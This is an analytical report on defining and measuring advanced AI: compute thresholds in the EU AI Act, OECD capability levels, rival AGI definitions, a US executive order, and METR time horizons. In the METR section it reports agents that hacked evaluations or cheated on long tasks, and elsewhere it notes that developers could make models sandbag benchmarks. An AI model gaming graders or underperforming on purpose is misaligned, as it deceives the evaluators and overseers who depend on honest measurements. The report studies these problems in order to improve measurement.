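The Act seems to favour the second aim. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models at a given time, and that the list may change. Under this reading, a model can leave the list because others have overtaken it, even though it is as capable as before. That makes sense if society has learned to handle the older model's abilities, but it is much less reassuring if the model can help someone build a weapon.

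### When more ability comes with less training

Regulators who examine models in order of training compute may put a less capable model first. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 is more capable.

Such reversals can happen partly because developers have changed how they divide their compute. Most of it has traditionally gone into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions or solve problems, and can add a lot of ability with little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original compute. They also cite an estimate that the Chinese company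 DeepSeek devoted about 20 percent of its R1 model's compute to post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. They roughly calculate that one main form of post-training for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training.

The count of training compute includes post-training but not the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token requires about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 2 × 10¹³ operations to write 100 tokens, and a hundred times as many to write 10,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases, so a legal threshold based on training compute cannot distinguish between them.

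Erben and colleagues would exclude the extra computation a model uses to reason about customers' requests from a threshold for developers, because it happens after the developer has finished the model. That argument is weaker when the developer also runs the model as a commercial service and decides how long it may reason. But this computation would be difficult to add to the legal count, because the total would depend on what each customer asked. Erben and colleagues would count reasoning that a model produces during its own training.

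### Compute as a filter

These problems make compute unsuitable for measuring how dangerous a model is, but defenders of compute thresholds want the law to use them only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with experts then examining what those models can do.

The researcher Sara Hooker objected that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is a filter, which can tolerate some mistakes if there is a way to correct them. When the EU threshold includes a harmless model, the developer can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk, and when the threshold misses a dangerous model, the Commission can designate it.

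A correction is harder to make below the line than above it. Above the line, the developer has to make the case, and it has the model, the staff and the test results. Below the line, the Commission has to find the model and gather the evidence itself. It may do so late, because a developer that falls below the line has no duty to announce the fact. The panel of scientists that can alert the Commission is also new, and held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

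The right threshold for a filter depends partly on how many models the regulator can examine. Erben and colleagues estimated that anywhere from 25 to 2,007 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. The higher number would overwhelm an office that could handle the lower one. Largely for this reason, they advise raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the level the American states already use, and reviewing it twice a year. Since a fourfold annual increase means doubling every six months, each review could plausibly double the threshold.

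They also considered tying the threshold automatically to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. This would keep the threshold up to date, but a company could raise it for everyone, itself included, by announcing a very large run. Smaller developers would also struggle to plan, because a competitor's decision could change their legal duties.

### Europe's search for a better line

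The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and can do so by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change. The text consolidated in July 2026 kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

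In October 2025 the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Others proposed ways to identify high-impact capabilities, to judge when a modified model has become a new one, and to use safety benchmarks and the number of users as further evidence. The views in these studies do not bind the Commission.

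Benchmarks are the most obvious supplement to a compute threshold because they test ability directly. Erben and colleagues warn that a single benchmark would be easy to cheat, since a developer could train its model to do badly on purpose (*sandbagging*). Combining varied tests into one score would make this harder. The tests still couldn't be run until the model existed, so they could supplement the advance notice that compute provides but not replace it.

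Even a model of ordinary ability could do widespread harm if its *reach*, or number of users, were large enough, for example if hundreds of millions of people relied on it for medical or political information. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study's framework for measuring and reporting reach. Annex XIII already allows the Commission to consider reach, though Bas had noted during the negotiations that the number of users becomes known only after release.

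The Commission is also gathering evidence beyond these measures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, presented a review of technological developments to the Act's advisory forum. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, none of which a developer can calculate from the number of parameters and training tokens.

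## Definitions that compare AI with people

Training compute describes how a developer made a model. Ministers more often want to know what a model can do in human terms, such as whether it could do the work of a clerk or a nurse. These comparisons are easy to grasp, but whoever makes them has to choose which people, which abilities and what standard to use. The OECD has made these choices in some detail, but many people who use the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" have not, including some who have written the terms into bills and contracts.

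### Nine abilities and five levels

In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which grade AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, including language and handling objects. The OECD chose abilities over tasks because a modern economy contains thousands of tasks, and most draw on several abilities that AI may acquire at different times.

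A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 on every scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers systems that reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Each step up marks a change in the kind of ability rather than a higher score on the same test.

On the OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory, for example, the way Google Search retrieves information is a level 1 achievement. Language models reached level 3 because they can also generalise from stored information to new situations, but they still cannot learn while in use. At level 4, a system would learn step by step from interacting with the world and notice gaps in its own knowledge. At level 5, it would no longer *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as fact, and would match people in every other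 aspect of the ability.

The experts rated current AI by the highest level at which any system performed reliably. They used formal tests where these existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. Language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, but social interaction and creativity have almost no formal tests, so ratings in those two areas depend heavily on the experts' judgement.

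The OECD has described the rule for awarding a level in two ways. In its account of the method, AI at a given level can reproduce *all* aspects of the ability up to that level, but in its commentary on the ratings, the OECD requires only *most* of them. For language, the experts awarded level 3 because language models met most of the other requirements, even though they thought the models lacked the advanced logical reasoning included in that level. Under the stricter rule, the rating would have been 2.

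The published ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024.

| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; social robots such as Sony's Aibo |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning software that follows explicit rules |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
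| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single AI system has this profile. Creativity is rated 3 because AlphaZero found surprising strategies in board games, but the experts considered language models typical of level 2. According to the OECD post *From PISA to AI*, the problem-solving rating of 2 is based on older rule-based software, and language models reached only level 1. A school that used the headline ratings to decide how far to trust a chatbot would therefore overestimate it on both abilities.

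The ratings also date from November 2024, and in early December 2026 they still seemed to be the latest available. The OECD had planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and its project page on Futurium, a European Commission website, lists keeping the indicators current as one of two priorities for that year. The ratings predate most of the systems that governments now worry about. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that two years earlier people knew AI mainly for simple tasks such as looking up information and making images, whereas the leading models now solve complex problems in many steps on their own. The OECD put off judging the AI agents released in 2025 until the next edition.

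### A scale for slow decisions

The indicators are most useful for planning education and work, where decisions take years and a coarse scale does little harm. Human abilities change slowly, so a scale built on them can last longer than a benchmark that the next model may saturate. A curriculum committee can also understand a level description without knowing what any test involves.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) has since used the indicators to compare AI with occupations, based on the level of each ability an occupation requires and how far current AI falls short. In an invented example covering three of the nine abilities, a job requires level 3 in language, 4 in social interaction and 3 in problem solving. The published ratings for AI are 3, 2 and 2, so the shortfalls are 0, 2 and 1, which add up to a gap of 3. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to what the job demands.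 If AI has since reached level 3 in social interaction, the published rating is outdated and the gap is too large for every job that needs more than level 2 in that ability.

Office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap, followed by production and by food preparation and serving. Kitchen work has a small total gap even though robots are at level 2 in handling objects, presumably because it makes modest demands on most other abilities. But a small total can hide a shortfall that stops AI from doing the job at all, since fluent language does not make up for being unable to pick up a wet plate. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* points out that the OECD does not offer the measure as a prediction of automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how employers organise work.

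The scale is much less suitable for detecting rapid change, because a system can improve a great deal without moving up a level. In vision, the experts had found a few systems with some level 4 capabilities but kept the rating at 3 because those systems were not yet reliable. That was the right rating for a ministry deciding whether to redesign a training course, but a security agency would also have wanted to know about the few more capable systems, since it has to worry about unreliable abilities too.

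The same level may also represent different degrees of difficulty across the nine scales. The OECD concedes that it placed solving hallucination at level 5 on one scale but critically evaluating knowledge at level 3 on another. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A one-level rise in language may therefore be a much larger or smaller advance than a one-level rise in vision, and an average of the nine ratings would mean little.

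The OECD suggests that its levels can help identify where ethical or safety concerns begin, for example in warfare or health care, but reaching a level triggers no automatic response, and governments decide what to do about those concerns. The OECD's plans include a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago, and work in 2027 on new tests for the levels that lack them. The survey would be more useful to forecasters than the scales are, because experts could report abilities that had begun to appear but were not yet dependable.

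The OECD also offers the indicators as a way to recognise AGI, which it suggests might mean level 5 on all nine scales. An advantage of this definition is that a system could not make up for poor reasoning with a vast memory. However, two of the scales concern robots. An AI system could take over all the research at an AI laboratory, little of which is physical work, while robotic manipulation remained at level 2. A government that waited for level 5 on every scale would probably miss most of the changes it wanted to prepare for.

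### Three ways to define general intelligence

Other definitions of AGI leave out robotics or treat it as one kind of work among many. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers work that society pays for, which is close to what a labour ministry wants to know about. But "most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, and the charter doesn't specify a test. The most convincing evidence would be employers handing over most of their work to machines and getting better results, but by then the ministry would have little need for a definition. Until then, someone has to judge from trials on samples of work, and OpenAI gave that decision to its own board.

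François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, objects to defining intelligence by performance. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any known task, so a high score may reflect the data more than the system. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew. By this definition, a program that reaches a given standard at chess after a hundred games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million. The ARC tests therefore use problems that are meant to be new to the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24 percent of a private set of problems that people find easy, though scores on the later ARC-AGI-3 have risen very quickly. ARC Prize can run such a test and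 keep the problems secret, but it has not set a score that would amount to AGI.

A third approach, proposed by a group of 33 researchers, uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and knowledge. The group defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. When they tested each ability separately, models did well on those that rely heavily on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories. The proposal gives ten abilities equal weight, so a system that was perfect at nine and had no lasting memory would score 90 percent, even though a person with the same memory problem would have trouble keeping a job. The separate scores are more informative than the total, and an outside laboratory could check them if it had the tests.

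Suppose a company trains a system on millions of past cases from every common occupation, until it does most paid work better than people do. The system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. But it needs thousands of attempts to learn a new game that a person learns in ten, so it does badly by Chollet's standard. If it keeps no memories between sessions, it also falls short of the well-educated adult standard. A second system might learn any new game as fast as a person but know no law, medicine or accounting. It would do well by Chollet's standard and fail the other two.

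Aguilera Briones applied rival definitions of AGI to the claim some people make that current models qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychological definition, under Chollet's, and under Google DeepMind's levels, which placed leading language models at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". There was too little evidence of machines replacing workers to judge the claim under OpenAI's type of definition. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so this is an illustration rather than a finding, and newer models might well change some of the results.

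Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about AI will not necessarily end the dispute, because the definitions reflect different values. That seems right for the systems of the next few years. A machine that did all paid work, learned as efficiently as a person and had no cognitive weaknesses would count as AGI under all of these definitions, but governments have to make most of their decisions before such a machine exists. Until then, if a law refers to "AGI", whoever chooses the test decides whether a system counts.

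### When a contract depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial stake in how artificial general intelligence (AGI) was defined. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The clause was meant to stop a commercial partner from controlling a technology that might transform society. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that OpenAI had reached it.

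In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check profits, but no one can check a claim about "most economically valuable work" in the same way. However, profit measures commercial success rather than capability. A company could in principle earn $100 billion from a mediocre assistant with a billion users, while a far more capable system kept for internal research might earn nothing.

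The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. The revision also made the verdict matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way. But OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft would end once the panel confirmed AGI. The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the companies did not announce what evidence it would use. Experts who favoured Chollet's definition could reject a system that those who favoured the charter's would accept.

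### Superintelligence in a Senate bill

"Superintelligence" normally means something beyond AGI. AP uses it for models that exceed human-level intelligence, and Google DeepMind reserves its highest level for a system that "outperforms 100% of humans", as quoted by the OECD. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a lower threshold in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). Their definition of artificial superintelligence covers systems that can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and may be able to change themselves in ways that could escape human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have these features.

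Since a system only has to match people, much of what others call AGI would count as superintelligence under the bill. The three parts are more specific than the "broad range of domains or tasks" in the later Sanders and Casar bill, but none is yet a test. "Long stretches" could mean a day or a year. Seeing a model evade control shows that it can, but its failure to do so in a laboratory does not prove that it can't. To apply the words "easily modified", researchers would have to test versions of the model that do not exist yet.

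The senators reduced the damage these ambiguities could do by basing the main duty on training compute. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a testing programme at the US Department of Energy before release, whether or not anyone thought it was superintelligent. The programme would collect evidence on risks, including how likely AI was to reach superintelligence, and report to Congress. A vague definition does less harm in this programme than in a ban, where a developer's criminal liability might depend on it.

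### Executive Order 14434

President Trump gave the term "superintelligence" a third meaning on 29 September 2026, when he directed federal agencies in Executive Order 14434 to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", except in statutes and existing documents. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

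Donald Trump's order on super intelligence gives a new name to whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The statute defines this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A program that recommends films meets this definition, so federal agencies should now call it super intelligence. It is easy to decide whether a system qualifies because the definition requires no particular level of ability.

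Trump also asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, for a new statutory definition within 60 days, which made it due on 28 November. The proposal must reflect the capabilities the order describes, including the ability to "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". That would be difficult to turn into a test, because ordinary software such as a word processor might meet it. Kratsios must also advise whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the current one. Expanding it could bring more software under existing laws, while limiting it to the most advanced models could remove ordinary AI systems from laws that now cover them.

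No proposal appears to be public as of 4 December 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order does not require publication, so Kratsios may have delivered one privately. The law firm adds that only Congress can change the statute. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the White House will need their votes to pass any definition it wants in the new Congress.

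The new name is spreading. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports that the Food and Drug Administration adopted it for public communications on 16 November and that the Commerce Department used it in an export notice on 27 November. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that the commission had announced no formal change by the end of November, and that a binding rule would probably need a long rulemaking process and could face a free-speech challenge.

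The renaming makes it harder to follow AI through federal documents. An agency that reports using more "super intelligence" may have bought a better chatbot or some scheduling software. The Pentagon's steering committee on AI futures will presumably have to follow the order in its report to Congress. If it wants to warn about systems that surpass people, it will need to describe what those systems can do, because the usual term for them now also covers software that recommends films.

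## Time horizon: how long a task AI can complete

Another way to measure an AI system's ability is by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR's version of this measure, the *time horizon*, is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's chart of these horizons is one of the most widely shared graphs in AI, though many of the people who share it misread it. It is popular partly because hours of work mean more to most people than a benchmark score.

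### How METR measures a horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has complete instructions and a result that a program can check. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can count as a task of many hours, because each repair may reveal a fault that nobody could have seen before.

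METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to attempt it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that in the original study, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people finish in 2 hours and 4.5 hours and a third gives up, the task's length is √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours.

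METR then chooses a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in total. Staff and language models check the runs for cheating. The whole evaluation normally takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

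Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls with each doubling of task length. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. METR takes the 80 percent horizon from the same curve, at the task length where the probability of success is 80 percent.

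### What one model's curve implies

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the slope. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so the exponent in the formula must equal ln 4, or 1.386. The 50 percent horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80 percent horizon (289 minutes against 27), which is 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.

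With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71 percent chance of success on a one-hour task, 43 percent on an eight-hour task and 33 percent on a sixteen-hour task. The success rate changes slowly with task length, so someone who wanted 95 percent reliability would have to limit the model to tasks of under two minutes, if the curve holds that far down. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 percent, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

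When the slope is shallow, giving an unsupervised system shorter tasks is a poor way to make it dependable. If the model's failures came from random slips at a steady rate per minute of work, a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes (289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The measured 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, so the model must fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

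METR's results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures. A company could safely hand over the tasks GPT-5 always completes if it knew which ones they were, but the time horizon doesn't identify them.

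The curve also became flatter during 2025. A forum post by tdko gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent. For GPT-5, it gives 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply slopes of about 0.63 for o3 and 0.56 for GPT-5. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon, which most headlines used, roughly tripled, while the 80 percent horizon grew by about a third.

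### From two seconds to sixteen hours

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

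The value for GPT-2 comes from the original task suite, and most of the others come from the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026. The choice of suite affects the estimate. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and about 3 hours on the new one.

Growth is exponential on both suites, but estimates of the doubling time vary by a factor of more than two. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration in 2024. When it released the larger suite, METR (2026) estimated shorter doubling times for recent models. It did not retest models from before 2023, so its long-run trend combines old estimates with new ones.

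| Period | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to 2025 | Original for the oldest models, then 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons doubled about every four months across models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months across models released in 2025 alone. It uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and suggests that part of the acceleration may come from developers' focus on coding.

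A trend over such a short period depends heavily on the last model in it. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 206-fold in 35 months, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time becomes 5.5 months. If it is 66 hours, the top of the interval, the doubling time becomes 3.5 months. A planner who needs a working estimate could reasonably use four to five months, but should be ready for either extreme.

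It is harder to judge whether progress sped up again in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50 percent success and on or slightly below it at 80 percent. He expected Mythos Preview to reach about 6 hours at 80 percent and proposed this as a test of acceleration. METR's chart now shows about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 1 hour for Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. The result is lower than Todd expected, but the increase is still faster than any trend in the table. However, this is only one model, and Todd points out that Anthropic may have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute.

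### Too few long tasks

The suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. The longest task takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. These tasks are a poor basis for measuring a model whose horizon may be longer than a working day, because METR can only locate a horizon precisely with plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the model fails.

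The shallow slope makes the problem worse. With a slope like Opus 4.5's, raising a model's success rate at a given task length from 50 to 60 percent doubles its horizon. Among 31 long tasks, ten percentage points is about three tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR's David Rein insisted the figures are extremely noisy. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration up to Opus 4.6 was real or a statistical artefact.

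Mistakes in the analysis can also change the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, which probably explains why Todd reports about 14 hours for Opus 4.6 and Lee reports 12. A change of that size matters little to a long-run trend, but a law with a threshold at 13 hours would have covered Opus 4.6 in February and no longer covered it after the correction in March.

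METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating has become a serious problem for measuring time horizons. A model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected output and copying it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon.

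METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite and 24 times the lowest figure. That gap is bigger than the one between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released 14 months apart. The lowest figure is the best guide to what Sol will do for an employer who wants the work done honestly. It may understate what Sol could do, since a run that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model would have failed without cheating.

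METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

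Both of those tests need people to judge the quality of the work, so time horizons for judgement tasks will take longer to measure than those for coding. Graders may also disagree about whether a model has succeeded.

METR doesn't promise to cover every important model. In mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. Outsiders can download the results and refit the curves, but they can't repeat the whole test because some tasks are private. A government that wanted a time horizon for every leading model would have to pay for the tests or run its own.

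### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR had acknowledged. A program scores every task, no task involves other people or agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Someone changing a payroll system faces all the difficulties that these tasks mostly leave out. For example, colleagues want different things, and an error may leave people unpaid.

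METR accepts the point, and its own research supports it. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole and not only by automatic tests. There is also reason to expect the gap to last. Developers train models by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can therefore more easily train models on tasks like those METR scores automatically.

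Witkin also criticizes the sample of people as very small and biased towards METR's own peers. METR says its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background a regular employee would have. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR biases the times in the other direction by averaging only those of people who succeeded. On a hard task, these people are likely to be the quickest, so the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical engineer.

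These errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. If every recorded human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. This holds only if the error is similar for short and long tasks. METR measured the human times for most short tasks but estimated them for most long ones, so the errors may differ.

The tasks are also nearly all about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a labour ministry can't apply the software figure to accountants, let alone nurses.

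A single model's time horizon depends heavily on how it is tested. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's flagship at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but on different tasks from METR's and without letting the model write out its reasoning. Placing that figure on METR's chart would wrongly suggest that AI had regressed by more than a year.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that 50 percent success is too low a bar because reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI. He adds that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room above the best models if the chart required 80 or 95 percent success. METR replies that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. But that reply is about the rate of growth, while Marcus is mainly talking about the level, and the two trends had diverged for Opus 4.5.

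Marcus's point weakens somewhat over time because the stricter measure is rising too. The longest 80 percent horizon was 20 minutes in mid-2025 and about 4 hours a year later. The right success rate also depends on how serious a failure would be, as it did for Irregular's cut-offs. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* adds that reliability matters more when success is hard to verify. An army can't accept a tool that fails half the time, though a programmer with good tests and backups can.

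### Inside OpenAI and Google

The best check on METR's figures comes from companies' records of how their own AI agents perform on everyday research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used such records to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. In September 2026, he found that OpenAI's figure had stayed near 15 minutes during the first half of the year. In November, with more data, he estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

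Naam calculates that forecasts based on METR's trend are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Differences in expertise explain part of the gap. An expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whom METR times, so what METR calls a ten-hour task may take an OpenAI researcher an hour. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the forecasts would be three to four times too high. The comparison also relies on horizons that other people extrapolated for the newest models rather than on METR's measurements.

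OpenAI's own summary of the data is much more like METR's chart. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

These results are compatible with Naam's. In a rough fit of METR's formula to each month's two success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The slope falls from 0.69 to 0.46, so OpenAI's curve flattened much as METR's curves had in 2025.

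Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and METR disagree less than they appear to. AI agents improved quickly at long research tasks that they sometimes complete, but only slowly at short ones that they should nearly always complete.

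### Operating autonomously for a long time

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR finds that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so an agent might complete a 16-hour task in an afternoon. Conversely, a simple program that checks a server every minute can run for years without help, but its horizon is close to zero because each check would take a person only a few seconds.

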